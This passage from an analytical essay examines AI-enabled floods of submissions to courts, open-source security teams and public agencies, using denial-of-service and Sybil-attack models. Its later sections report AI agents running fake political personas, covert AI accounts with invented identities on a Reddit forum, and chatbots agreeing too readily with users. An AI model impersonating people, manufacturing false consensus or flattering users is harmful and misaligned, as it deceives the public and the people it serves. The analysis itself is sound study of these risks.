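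Grouping people wouldn't solve this, because the nearest equivalent of a cluster might be a law firm or an association that the regulator already knows, and people who belong to neither would fare worst.

The request rate per source carries over better to submissions. An office can count how many submissions each person sends, and a surge in which thousands of people each write once looks like a flash event, a sudden rise in legitimate traffic. These counts are useful evidence as long as the names are real.

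### Attacks that imitate a crowd

Attackers soon learned to imitate ordinary visitors. *Botz-4-Sale* (Kandula, Katabi and colleagues, 2005) describes botnets, networks of thousands of hijacked machines, that browsed a site much as customers would and often sent requests that took a lot of work to answer. In one case, the attackers ran huge numbers of queries through the victim's search engine. This is the closest that network attacks come to qualitative flooding, since the work needed to answer each request does as much damage as the number of requests.

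Kandula and colleagues write that such requests differ from legitimate ones "in intent but not in content", so an engineer can't identify them by inspection. Their defence, Kill-Bots, therefore relies on how the sender behaves. When the server's load passes a threshold, each new visitor gets a picture puzzle. People solve it, or they try a few times and leave. The hijacked machines can't solve it but keep sending requests, so the server blocks any address that leaves 32 puzzles unanswered. Once the server has found the attacking machines, it stops setting puzzles, and people who couldn't solve them can use the site again.

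Kill-Bots also limits how many new visitors the server admits, so that those it lets in get proper service. In tests, a protected server withstood attacks about a hundred times heavier than an unprotected one could. In a simulated flash crowd, a surge of legitimate visitors, it delivered almost twice as much useful data as an unprotected one.

Like Kill-Bots, an institution could manage its load without first deciding who is hostile. The method Kill-Bots uses would be harder to adopt, because it chooses at random which new visitors to admit, and a court can't refuse claims at random.

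The mathematics behind Kill-Bots also helps explain when a filter is worth having. If a server can check *B* visitors in the time it takes to answer one request, Kandula and colleagues calculate that the filter lets it survive attacks *B* times as heavy without serving its legitimate users any less. In their example, a server can send 6,000 puzzles a second or answer 1,000 requests, so *B* is 6.

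Suppose the overloaded office tries the same thing with a three-minute check, so that *B* is 5. Checking 320 submissions takes 16 hours, which leaves 34 hours for proper reading, enough for 136 submissions. If 120 of the 320 are worthless and the check catches every one, 200 still need reading and the backlog grows by 64 a week, compared with 120 without the check. But if all 320 deserve to be read, the check removes nothing and the backlog grows by 184 a week.

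The office does worse than the server partly because it had no spare time, while the server in the example was using only half its capacity before the attack. The larger problem is that a filter saves work only if some submissions can be discarded. An office that assumes it is under attack may spend hours looking for attackers and fall further behind.

### AI floods as "DDoS"

Rosenthal applies the term "DDoS" to AI-written material in scholarly publishing, software security and political debate. The comparison fits the effort of sending and reading submissions well, but the senders' purpose less well. Rosenthal describes AI as attacking scholarly publishing, but the people who submit the papers want journals to accept them, much as the people who sent stories to Clarkesworld wanted to sell them. He traces the problem to bad incentives that existed long before AI, and Gartenberg and colleagues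 point to the pressure on researchers to publish more.

Websites usually defend against denial-of-service attacks by using a company such as Cloudflare, which puts its own machines between the bots and their target. On DSHR's Blog, Rosenthal concludes that there doesn't seem to be any way to do the same in publishing, software security or politics, and he finds it hard to be optimistic about any of them.

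Four days earlier, however, he had proposed two filters for journals. Editors could reject any paper that scored above a set level on AI-detection software, if authors could run the same software before submitting. Each journal could also train its own AI reviewers on its past papers and use them for a first pass, so that human reviewers had less to read.

A network filter looks at where traffic comes from and how it behaves, but neither of these filters works that way. The detection software looks at how someone wrote a paper, which, as Rosenthal says, doesn't settle whether the paper is right. An AI reviewer would assess the research itself, and it might well take little enough effort to restore the balance between submitting papers and reading them. But a journal that used one would be delegating part of its judgment, and a mistake would mean rejecting good work. Rosenthal is therefore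 too pessimistic if he means that nothing can reduce the load, though he has a stronger case if he is warning that institutions can't expect to screen submissions without judging them.

### When the reports are real

The comparison with denial of service probably fits security reports about free software best. Anyone can send a report, AI has made reports much easier to produce, and small teams of experts have to weigh the evidence in each one.

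One of these teams maintains curl, a data transfer tool with an estimated 30 billion installations. In *The pressure* (2026), a post on daniel.haxx.se, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes how a different problem replaced the bad AI reports he had complained about. The project had paid rewards for real vulnerabilities since 2019, and in earlier years more than 15% of reports described one. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in plausible reports of flaws that didn't exist, some of which took a long time to disprove.

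Stenberg stopped the rewards at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive for false reports, and at first far fewer arrived. By spring the number had climbed again, but the reports were better. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reported that the confirmed share was back at about 15 to 16% and the volume had doubled. Twice as many reports with three times the share confirmed would give the team about six times as many real vulnerabilities. By late May, more than one report was arriving each day, and Stenberg wrote that the backlog would grow unless the team handled them at roughly that speed.

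A real report takes more work than a false one. The team can close a false report once someone has disproved it. For a real one, they have to write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared, publish an explanation and keep in touch with the person who found it. Makers of other products then have to test and distribute the fix. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that some AI-suggested fixes were almost exactly right, although more often a person had to read an overlong report and work out the fix. Rosenthal's claim in May that AI helps with none of the work that follows a report now looks too strong.

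The length of the reports also makes this a case of qualitative flooding. Stenberg complains that every report now runs to hundreds of lines and is often repetitive. He thinks a good report begins with a short paragraph in which a person explains the problem.

People who object to AI have told Stenberg to "ignore the slop". He answers that the reports are typically accurate and that ignoring a real vulnerability leaves curl's users exposed. He also says that all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI in some way, so a filter that rejected AI-assisted reports would have rejected them all.

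One of those reports described a serious flaw that the project could have missed with such a filter. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's AI scanning service to find the flaw, which could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. It was the first flaw the project had rated as high severity since 2023. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the team brought its next release forward to 14 October because of it, and fixed 21 lesser vulnerabilities at the same time.

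The team has tried several ways to cope, including refusing all vulnerability reports in July, a pause similar to Clarkesworld's closure in 2023. The maintainers rested and caught up with other work, and no emergency arose. Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while, but he couldn't yet say whether attackers had gained from it. He also expected that some researchers had saved their reports for August.

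Since 26 October, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public. This lets outsiders help assess the reports and write fixes, though each report still takes as much work. It also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix, so the project still handles serious vulnerabilities in private. Public reporting makes sense for curl because the team lacks people who can judge reports, whereas a network operator would gain nothing by publishing attack traffic and asking strangers to read it.

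The next surge came by invitation. The project had signed up for Anthropic's scanning service, and on 5 November it received 45 reports of vulnerabilities in one message. Stenberg gives the team's verdicts:

- five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity;
- 36 were ordinary bugs;
- three were not even bugs;
- one was wrong, and its suggested change would have created the flaw it warned about.

Of the 45 submissions, 41 identified something to fix, but most overstated its importance. The team had also raised its standard for calling a flaw a vulnerability. This reduced follow-up work without excluding anyone, but it could lead the team to dismiss a flaw that later proves harmful. Stenberg said the project might leave the scheme if the findings stayed so trivial. The team was short of time even though nobody had attacked curl.

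In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel used by most of the world's servers, wrote that AI bug reports had made the project's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" (*Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4*, carried on the linux.org forum). Many reports were duplicates because different people were using the same tools and finding the same bugs. The list's members spent their time forwarding reports or replying that someone had fixed the problem weeks ago.

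Each of these senders may have been trying to help, but the list was private, so none could see what the others had sent. The kernel's guide for reporters, *Security bugs*, now tells people to treat any bug they find with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find it at once, often on the same day. It still tells them to withhold the code that triggers the bug, since that could cause harm. Public reports should also make it easier for researchers to check whether a bug has already been reported.

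DSHR's Blog recounts that Torvalds also asked people who use AI to find bugs to read the documentation and write a fix before sending anything. This is a form of effort balancing, since it moves some of the work back to the sender. The LOCKSS designers had to make computers perform calculations that served no other purpose, whereas writing a good fix does part of the maintainers' job, although the maintainers still have to check it.

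## Who is sending the new volume

Public services in many countries now report surges like those that overwhelmed curl and the Linux kernel's security list. Officials often blame AI, and some describe the senders as bots or abusers. Schmitz and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on who the senders are. They searched for surges in 12 countries, including Brazil, Germany, Japan and the United States.

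### A search across twelve countries

The researchers covered 13 areas of government in each country. Ten were public services such as benefits, housing and tax, and the other three were public participation, complaints to regulators and requests for official information. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services that might be affected. Language models then gathered and reviewed evidence, and one of the researchers made the final decisions. A case had to meet three conditions:

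- AI could plausibly make the service easier to use, for instance by drafting a complaint that someone could then submit online.
- Official statements or another good source showed a matching change in demand.
- An official or a credible third party, such as an established newspaper, attributed the change to AI.

Only 84 cases, under 4% of the candidates, qualified, and they came from 11 jurisdictions. The third condition excluded the most candidates. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only third parties did in the other 26. Courts and legal services were the largest group, with 19 cases.

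In 87% of the cases, the surge came from people who had a language model write the text and did the rest by hand. Unlike the owners of hijacked machines in a botnet, these people chose to send something. The researchers found no evidence yet of AI agents navigating government websites on their own.

Schmitz and colleagues classed 60% of the cases as quantitative flooding and 90% as qualitative, with 50% in both groups. That leaves only eight cases in which numbers alone rose, but such cases may be undercounted because officials notice long letters more easily. A judge can often recognise a chatbot's style in a 40-page argument, but a short online form that AI filled in looks like any other.

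### Good faith, fraud and campaigns

Schmitz and colleagues found that most cases involved ordinary people using the service in good faith. Others involved individuals trying to cheat for their own benefit, and a few were organised hostile campaigns. The researchers give no counts for these groups, and their template for recording cases has no field for the senders' intentions, so "most" is their overall reading rather than a measurement.

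In an example of individual bad faith, people in Brazil tried to obtain a temporary disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates. This fraud violates the integrity of the benefit system because the certificates are not authentic. But a fraudster, like the people who sent generated stories to Clarkesworld, needs the institution to stay open and keep paying. Limits on volume would do little to prevent this fraud, because a single false certificate can succeed even when few claims arrive.

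The organised campaigns include mass requests for official information and challenges to voter rolls in the United States. Many states allow a private citizen to challenge another voter's registration, and election officials then have to investigate. A group that files challenges in bulk can take up a lot of officials' time, and eligible voters may have to defend their registration. These cases come closest to an attack of any in the dataset, but the challengers are using a legal procedure, and some may sincerely believe that the rolls are wrong.

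Businesses also send some of the new volume. Claims management companies have long filed templated claims for customers, such as claims for flight delays, and taken a share of the payout. The dataset includes objections to property valuations in the Netherlands, where lawmakers responded by stopping such intermediaries from collecting fees on certain requests. These companies have a commercial reason to file more claims, but their customers may be entitled to every payment.

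Schmitz and colleagues say their data can't establish how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. Only 25 of the cases have figures for volume over time, and some of those increases began before ChatGPT existed. The dataset is also skewed towards surges that officials noticed and discussed in public.

The researchers argue that anyone who doubts AI's role would have to explain why so many sources in different countries independently made the same mistake. This is reasonable, but the sources may not be fully independent. Officials everywhere have read the same news about AI, and an agency with a backlog has some reason to prefer an explanation outside its control.

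### Australian information requests

One of the dataset's ten illustrative cases has a disputed attribution. In September 2025, the Australian health minister, Mark Butler, defended a bill to ban anonymous freedom-of-information requests and charge an application fee. He said the government was "being inundated by anonymous requests" and that he was sure many of them were "AI bot-generated". Startup Daily's *Why Albanese government claims that AI is behind a surge in FOI* (2025) reported that several hundred requests to the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, were not generated by AI bots, according to the regulator's published documents.

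An official's statement was enough to meet Schmitz and colleagues' third condition, even if someone disputed it. One contested case is a reason to treat an official attribution as evidence of what officials believe, which may differ from what happened, though it doesn't discredit the other 83 cases.

Butler's phrase also doesn't distinguish between a bot that files requests automatically, which may have nobody behind it who wants an answer, and a person who wants an answer and asks a chatbot to word the request. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which oversees the system, accepts that people may use AI to help them make a request. Its *ICON alert edition 24* also notes that the law doesn't require requesters to identify themselves. An anonymous request written with AI can therefore be within the rules.

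The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner received 2,206 applications to review agencies' decisions on information requests in the nine months to March 2026, 46% more than in the same period a year earlier. Privacy complaints rose by 73%. These totals don't separate submissions written with AI from the rest.

The merit of the extra requests is harder to judge than the merit of a lawsuit. Requesters don't need a good reason for wanting a document, so a request has merit if the law entitles them to see it. Applications for review could rise because people are making weaker requests, or because agencies are wrongly refusing more sound ones. The outcomes of the reviews would help to show which is happening.

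### German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance. Someone who can't wait for a full judgment, perhaps because a benefit has stopped, can apply for a provisional order. In Duisburg, these applications rose by 53.2% in 2025, from 705 to 1,080, according to the Sozialgericht Duisburg's annual report, *Pressebericht 2025*. Ordinary suits rose by only 10.2%, and the total caseload grew by 13.4%.

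The court thinks AI is largely responsible for the jump in urgent applications, many of which came from people without a lawyer. It says they use AI to overcome language barriers or because they can't find a specialist lawyer. According to a Bundestag document, Germany has about 1,600 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,300 in employment law.

The resulting documents are often extremely long, and some cite laws or judgments that don't exist. Schmitz and colleagues mention submissions of more than 4,000 pages to German social courts. The judges' association NRV (2026) points out that judges still have to examine AI-written arguments carefully. These submissions harm the courts, but Duisburg describes the senders as people seeking help with a legal problem.

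The court can't directly measure AI's share of the increase. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) explains that people rarely label AI-written filings, so estimates rest on judges' experience and vary between areas of law. The increase also has other causes. Duisburg's report describes a group of disputes over assistants for children in nurseries, most of them urgent applications, that arose because a regional authority changed its approval practice.

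Hardship may be another cause. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports figures from a study that three advocacy groups presented. From January to July 2026, urgent cases against jobcentres, the offices that pay basic income support, were up 125% on the same months of 2025, and ordinary suits were up about 19%. The study gives growing financial pressure on people with low incomes as a possible explanation.

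Hardship could also help explain why urgent applications grew fastest. At Duisburg in 2025, an ordinary suit took 13.65 months on average and an urgent case took 1.65 months. Someone who can't pay the rent has a good reason to file an urgent application. Hardship may well have given people a reason to contest decisions that AI then helped them contest.

Senior judges doubt that the extra claims had merit. In an interview with Rath (2026), published as *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, the president of the Federal Social Court, the highest court in this branch, warned of a blockage of the courts. The headline refers to AI-written filings "that lead to nothing". Courts see these filings at first hand, and an invented judgment certainly wastes their time. But a badly argued application can still come from someone whose benefit the jobcentre wrongly cut.

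The available success rates don't separate AI-written claims from others. According to Sell, about a third of the suits against jobcentres that ended in 2025 led to a full or partial correction. Objections are the step before a suit, and 51% of the successful ones were due to mistakes or omissions by the administration. The success rate for suits was lower at Duisburg, where 17.2% of those over basic income support, about one in six, succeeded at least in part.

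None of these figures isolates the new urgent applications. A useful study would compare the success rate and the number of successful urgent applications before and after the surge. If applications doubled from 100 to 200 while the success rate fell from 30% to 20%, a court would grant 40 instead of 30. The average application would be weaker, but ten more people would have obtained something they were owed.

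### Self-represented litigants in US federal courts

The United States has better data on outcomes. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about two decades, roughly 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer (a "pro se" litigant). In the 2025 fiscal year, the share rose to 16.8% and the number of such cases reached 41,490, compared with an average of 23,210 a year from 2005 to 2022.

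Almost all of the increase comes from plaintiffs rather than defendants. It is concentrated in fields such as civil rights and consumer credit, where drafting the first document is much of the work, and hardly appears in fields such as patents. In all but six states, filings in 2025 exceeded the highest annual total from before the AI period. Vermont stands out because a particular group of immigration litigants chose its court strategically, but in most of the country no single group is behind the increase.

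Shah and Levy also ran AI-detection software on 1,600 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) filed by people with and without lawyers. The software flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The share it flagged then rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. They find the pattern hard to explain without AI, though they don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise in filings.

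If AI had mainly encouraged hopeless lawsuits, judges should now be dismissing a much larger share. Shah and Levy compared the outcomes of self-represented cases that closed within 180 days.

| Outcome | Before the AI period | AI period |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | About 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | About 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

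These shares changed only modestly while the number of cases roughly doubled. Settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. If courts had blocked the whole increase, they would have avoided about 1,300 dismissals a quarter but also prevented about 500 settlements.

Settlements and the low win rate are both imperfect evidence of whether these cases have merit. A defendant may settle a weak case to avoid the cost of fighting it, and self-represented plaintiffs did badly long before chatbots. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites research showing that they lost 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017.

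A second study, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), found that complaints that seemed AI-written were weaker. It compared freely drafted complaints in two broad categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. A complaint counted as AI-flagged if it scored highly on a combination of even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that chatbots favour. Among complaints that had reached an end, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. The flagged complaints contained more legal citations but did not win more often.

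The two findings are compatible. Fewer than a fifth of the complaints in Cohen-Sasson's comparison were flagged, so a gap of 7.5 percentage points would raise the overall dismissal rate by little more than one point. Many recent cases are also still open, and the slower ones may turn out differently.

Cohen-Sasson offers several possible reasons for the gap. Chatbots may be better at legal style than at stating the facts a judge needs. Easier drafting may also bring in weaker cases, and a chatbot that agrees too readily with its user can make a poor claim seem strong. Someone misled this way would add to the court's workload while sincerely believing in the case.

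Critics dispute how much of the rise AI explains. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy neglected economic hardship and the federal retreat from enforcement in 2025. When agencies stop suing on behalf of consumers and workers, more people may have to sue for themselves. Self-represented filings also grew by nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013, a period that included the Great Recession, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

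Hardship probably contributed, but the recent rise is much steeper than the earlier one. Under both explanations, the cases come from people with grievances who couldn't get or didn't want a lawyer, not from attackers.

Many of them were not among the poorest litigants, though. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford to file, fell from 42.3% to 35.9% as filings rose. AI may have helped many people who could pay the filing fee but not a lawyer.

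The burden on courts is growing even without attackers. Shah and Levy found that cases take no longer to resolve than before, but each self-represented case now generates 38% more entries in the court's record during its first 180 days. Lawyers are adding to the volume too, as cases in which people have lawyers generate 23% more entries. Each entry, such as a motion or a response, may need somebody's attention.

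### Papers written for a career

Scholarly submissions, such as the extra manuscripts at *Organization Science*, come from a different mix of motives. Universities often consider publications when they hire and promote, so a researcher can benefit from one more paper even if few people need to read it.

Benefit claimants can contest only decisions that an authority has made, which puts some limit on the number of claims, but there is no similar limit on the number of papers. An author can also send a rejected paper to another journal, so the same manuscript may take time from several sets of reviewers.

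Merit also means something different in each setting. If a jobcentre makes the same mistake in a thousand cases, every claimant affected deserves a correction, whereas a thousand papers that make the same sound but minor point don't all deserve publication. Reviewers may have to read many of them to find that out. An honest researcher can therefore add to a flood of papers that does little for scholarship without doing anything editors would recognise as an attack.

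Universities could reduce this pressure by giving less weight to publication counts. Courts have no equivalent remedy, because claimants come for money or protection they may be legally entitled to.

### The vexatious litigant

Vexatious litigants, who existed long before AI, are the senders who fit the security vocabulary least well. A vexatious litigant files many meritless claims, often about the same grievance. As Schmitz and colleagues explain, the person is entitled to file each claim, but together the claims can overwhelm a court. Many legal systems let a judge declare someone vexatious, after which the person needs permission to file again.

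A vexatious litigant's filings as a whole abuse the system, so "legitimate user" is a poor description. "Attacker" may also be wrong, because some vexatious litigants want the court to keep working and to agree with them. They are convinced that they have suffered an injustice and that the next judge will see it.

A filter that examined one filing at a time would miss the abuse, which lies in the pattern. Counting filings per person, like measuring the request rate from one address, would work better, but it would also flag other kinds of frequent filers. Georgetown Law notes that a handful of companies bring most of what it calls predatory debt-collection lawsuits. A simple limit on numbers would probably catch those companies before most vexatious litigants, and it couldn't distinguish a company with sound claims from one that hopes defendants won't respond. A judge has to look at what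 the earlier cases were about and why they failed, and by then the court has already spent time on them.

Drafting takes effort, which has so far kept vexatious litigants rare enough for courts to deal with them individually. Schmitz and colleagues warn that AI agents could make them much more common. There is little sign that such litigants account for the present rise in filings in US federal courts. A preliminary analysis by Shah and Levy, which matched litigants by surname only, suggests that repeat filing has grown but explains only a small part of the increase.

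Cohen-Sasson found that 79.4% of the complaints flagged as likely AI-written came from people whose names had not appeared before in the sample, compared with 70.2% of the unflagged ones. Some of these people may have sued earlier in another court or over another kind of dispute, but those who were new to litigation had no record of abuse for a judge to examine.

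## The Sybil attack and what an institution counts

Unless each person uses only one name, a court can't reliably count how often someone files. Someone who files under twenty names looks like twenty newcomers. This is a Sybil attack, named after a 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. John Douceur of Microsoft Research analysed it in 2002 for peer-to-peer systems, in which computers deal with one another directly.

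### Douceur's model

Douceur separates entities from identities. An entity is an actual participant, such as a computer, and an identity is a label it presents to others. A computer on a large network sees only identities and has to infer how many entities are behind them. "Correct" entities follow the rules and present one identity each, while "faulty" ones may do anything their resources allow, including presenting several.

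The attack defeats redundancy. If a system stores copies of a file on three machines for safety, but the three are one machine under three names, a single failure destroys every copy.

The model assumes that every message arrives within a fixed time, so nobody can deny service by flooding the network. The Sybil attack works even under this assumption, which favors the defender. Similarly, an office could have ample time to read every submission and still be wrong about how many people sent them.

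Without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, the only direct way to show that two identities belong to different entities is to give them a task that one entity couldn't do alone. A system might send each identity a puzzle that takes the slowest computer a minute to solve. Douceur proves four short results, or lemmas, about the limits of such tests.

- **Lemma 1.** An entity with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can present ρ identities. A computer ten times as fast as the slowest can solve ten puzzles in the minute. A harder puzzle doesn't help, because it shuts out the slowest honest computer first.
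- **Lemma 2.** The system must test all identities at the same time. Otherwise one entity can pass under one name, reuse its resources to pass under the next, and continue without limit. Schools avoid this by making every candidate sit an exam at the same hour.
- **Lemma 3.** If *q* existing members can vouch for a newcomer, then *q* faulty entities can vouch for any number of false identities.
- **Lemma 4.** Even one weak faulty entity can gain extra identities if members test newcomers at different times. Suppose a newcomer needs five vouchers and there are 100 correct members. The faulty entity can show a different name to each of 20 groups of five, and each group will vouch for it in good faith.

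Douceur concludes that if each faulty entity can present *g* identities, a system able to tolerate a fraction φ of faulty identities can tolerate only a fraction φ/*g* of faulty entities. If φ is 1/3 and *g* is 10, the system can tolerate only one faulty entity in thirty.

This rule is slightly conservative, because the forged identities also increase the total. If one of 21 entities is faulty and forges 10 identities, the other 20 bring the total to 30, of which exactly a third are forged. By either calculation, a system designed to tolerate a third of its members being hostile can fail when fewer than one in twenty are.

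### Writing as an identity test

Douceur's paper opens with a quotation from Judith Donath, who studied identity in online communities. She wrote that some claim people can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". The effort of writing limited both the number of submissions and how many people a forger could pretend to be.

Suppose a consultation stays open for 12 weeks and a convincing letter takes three hours to write. Someone who forged letters for 40 hours a week could produce 160. If a chatbot cut the time to three minutes, the same person could produce 9,600. Suppose also that an official would be misled once a third of the letters were false. The 160 forgeries would be enough only if there were no more than 320 genuine letters, but 9,600 would be enough even if there were 19,200.

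The letters also have to look as though different people wrote them. This used to take skill, and investigators could often find copied passages. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of how to detect influence campaigns, notes that language models remove much of this overlap with no extra effort, because each message can be a new paraphrase or a translation. AI therefore raises *g* wherever an institution relied on the effort of writing as its test.

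Giving everyone the same chatbot would not restore the test. A consultation doesn't require people to write simultaneously, so Lemma 2 applies, and the number of submissions a forger can write depends on how long each one takes. A chatbot shortens that time for the forger, whatever tools other people use.

Douceur warned that systems can rely on protections nobody planned. One storage network identified machines partly by their internet addresses, so it depended on whoever allocated the addresses. A proposed privacy feature for the internet would have weakened that protection, although its designers had a different purpose. Chatbots have similarly weakened an unplanned protection in written consultations.

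### Counting heads and weighing reasons

A Sybil attack succeeds when a system treats the number of identities as the number of independent judgements. The harm to an institution depends on how it uses that number.

| Process | What the decision depends on | If one person appears as a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | How many voters choose each option | 99 false votes count |
| Open online poll | The share of respondents who hold each view | The result shifts towards that person's view |
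| Petition | The number of signatures | It may pass a threshold without enough support |
| Reputation score | The number of ratings and their average | A stranger looks widely trusted |
| Court | Evidence and law | The argument is no stronger, but takes longer to read |
| Peer review | The reviewers' reasons | An editor may mistake one opinion for a consensus |
| Expert consultation | Facts and reasoning | One observation may look independently confirmed |

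The first four processes count participants. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that Sybil attacks can saturate "any process that uses the number of agents as a signal". In their example, an AI agent registers several identities and uses three of them to praise a fourth. Another agent then checks the fourth identity's reputation and finds what looks like a well-reviewed trading partner.

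An institution can make its counts safer by choosing the participants itself. A pollster who draws a random sample from a reliable list decides whom to ask, so a forger can't volunteer a hundred times, as they could in an open online poll.

The last three processes are supposed to weigh reasons, which makes them harder to corrupt this way. If one engineer proves that a valve will fail, the proof is no stronger when a hundred engineers submit it. Public comments on regulations are harder to classify, because the law may not treat them as votes but officials and campaigners often count them.

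Even an institution that weighs reasons counts reports when it relies on testimony. If a hundred engineers each report having seen the valve fail, their agreement is evidence that the fault is common. If one person wrote all hundred reports, the regulator has at most one observation and may order an expensive recall based on it. An institution can check an argument without knowing who made it, but a report of what someone saw is evidence only if that person was there.

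### Real people who are not independent

A thousand real people might ask the same chatbot what to think about a draft rule and send in its answer. Nobody has forged an identity, so there is no Sybil attack. But if the chatbot has misunderstood the rule, many of the comments may contain the same mistake.

Statisticians have a way to estimate how much information such a group provides. Suppose *n* people each estimate how many businesses a rule would close. Their errors have the same variance, σ², a measure of how widely they are spread, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. The variance of the group's average is then

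σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

For independent people *r* is zero, and the variance is σ² divided by their number. The number of independent people whose average would be equally reliable is therefore

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With a correlation of 0.05, 1,000 people are worth 1,000 / 50.95, or about 20, independent voices. A correlation that low would be hard to notice by comparing two people, but it has a large effect on a crowd. At the same correlation, ten people would be worth about seven independent voices, a hundred about 17, and ten thousand still only about 20. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general limit as 1/*r* independent members, however large the group.

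The principle long predates chatbots. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

The 0.05 figure is only an illustration, and experiments have found much higher correlations between AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent models with the same individual accuracy.

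Using models from different companies helped little, and the three most correlated pairs in the experiment each combined models from two companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) tested predictions about share prices and found that three models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three were worth little more than one.

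Human judges are not fully independent either. Kohli estimated that groups of ten were equivalent to between four and six independent judges, though this estimate is rougher because it comes from pooled answers.

These experiments tested models working alone. People who use a chatbot can add their own knowledge or reject its advice, so the correlation among them is probably lower, though some evidence suggests it isn't zero. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), earlier research found that AI help can make different people's writing more alike and steer users towards views the model favours. In one of those studies, by Doshi and Hauser, AI-generated ideas improved individual stories but made them more alike. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several assistants with different roles might expose writers to a wider range of ideas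 than one would.

The formula is useful for judging estimates of fact, but it would be unfair to apply it to people's interests. If a rule would evict a thousand tenants, all of them stand to lose their homes, even if one chatbot drafted their letters. Voters have long taken opinions from the same newspapers, unions and churches, and nobody reduces their votes to an effective number.

An institution also can't measure *r* by comparing the wording of submissions. Two people may use the same chatbot to express opinions they formed separately, or they may both repeat a chatbot's mistake in different words.

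| Who sent the comments | Separate people | Independent judgements | Identity check | Check for similar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person posing as 1,000 people, with AI varying the wording | 1 | 1 | Stops nearly all, if it works | May miss them |
| 1,000 people who asked one chatbot what to think | 1,000 | Perhaps far fewer | Passes all | May flag all as one sender |
| 1,000 people who asked one chatbot to word their own views | 1,000 | Up to 1,000 | Passes all | May flag all as one sender |

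The check for similar text is particularly unhelpful here because it can miss the forger and flag the honest commenters. The identity check works against forgery but can't show whether real people thought for themselves, which also limits its use against what *IO Factory* (2026) calls "cyborg propaganda", in which a central organiser shapes AI-written messages that go out through real people's accounts.

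To judge whether a thousand comments confirm a fact, a regulator could ask how each commenter knows it. Twenty first-hand accounts from different towns would be better evidence than a thousand copies of a chatbot's estimate.

### AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI could combine false identities with false agreement. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

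- each agent keeps a persistent identity and memory;
- the agents pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content;
- they adapt in real time to how people respond;
- they need little human oversight;
- they can operate across several platforms.

People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. A swarm could fake a broad consensus by placing seemingly unconnected supporters in many online communities, including ones that usually disagree. A crowd's combined judgement can be better than an expert's, but this depends on its members judging independently. Someone who mistook a swarm for a crowd would give one operator's message the weight of thousands of opinions.

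Schroeder and colleagues separate documented evidence from predictions. Their main historical case is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that used human staff to run false Twitter accounts around the 2016 US election. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. More recently, language models have changed people's firmly held beliefs in laboratory experiments, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States.

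None of this amounts to a swarm as they define it. They make "conditional claims" about the harms that swarms might do, such as manufactured consensus or a collapse of trust in courts and electoral commissions. Whether these harms occur would depend on how platforms rank posts and what they reward, among other things.

Some documented operations have since come closer to the definition. Candid.Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas* describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 personas on Facebook and X to promote its clients' political views. The operators used the AI model Claude both to write for the personas and to make decisions about their activity. The personas engaged with thousands of real accounts.

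In another case, researchers covertly ran AI agents with invented identities on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum meant for deliberation, where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment, and the moderators made it public the following month. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the agents' comments, including how the agents adopted social identities to gain authority. Even a single invented identity can do harm in this forum, because a reader may mistake a made-up experience for real testimony.

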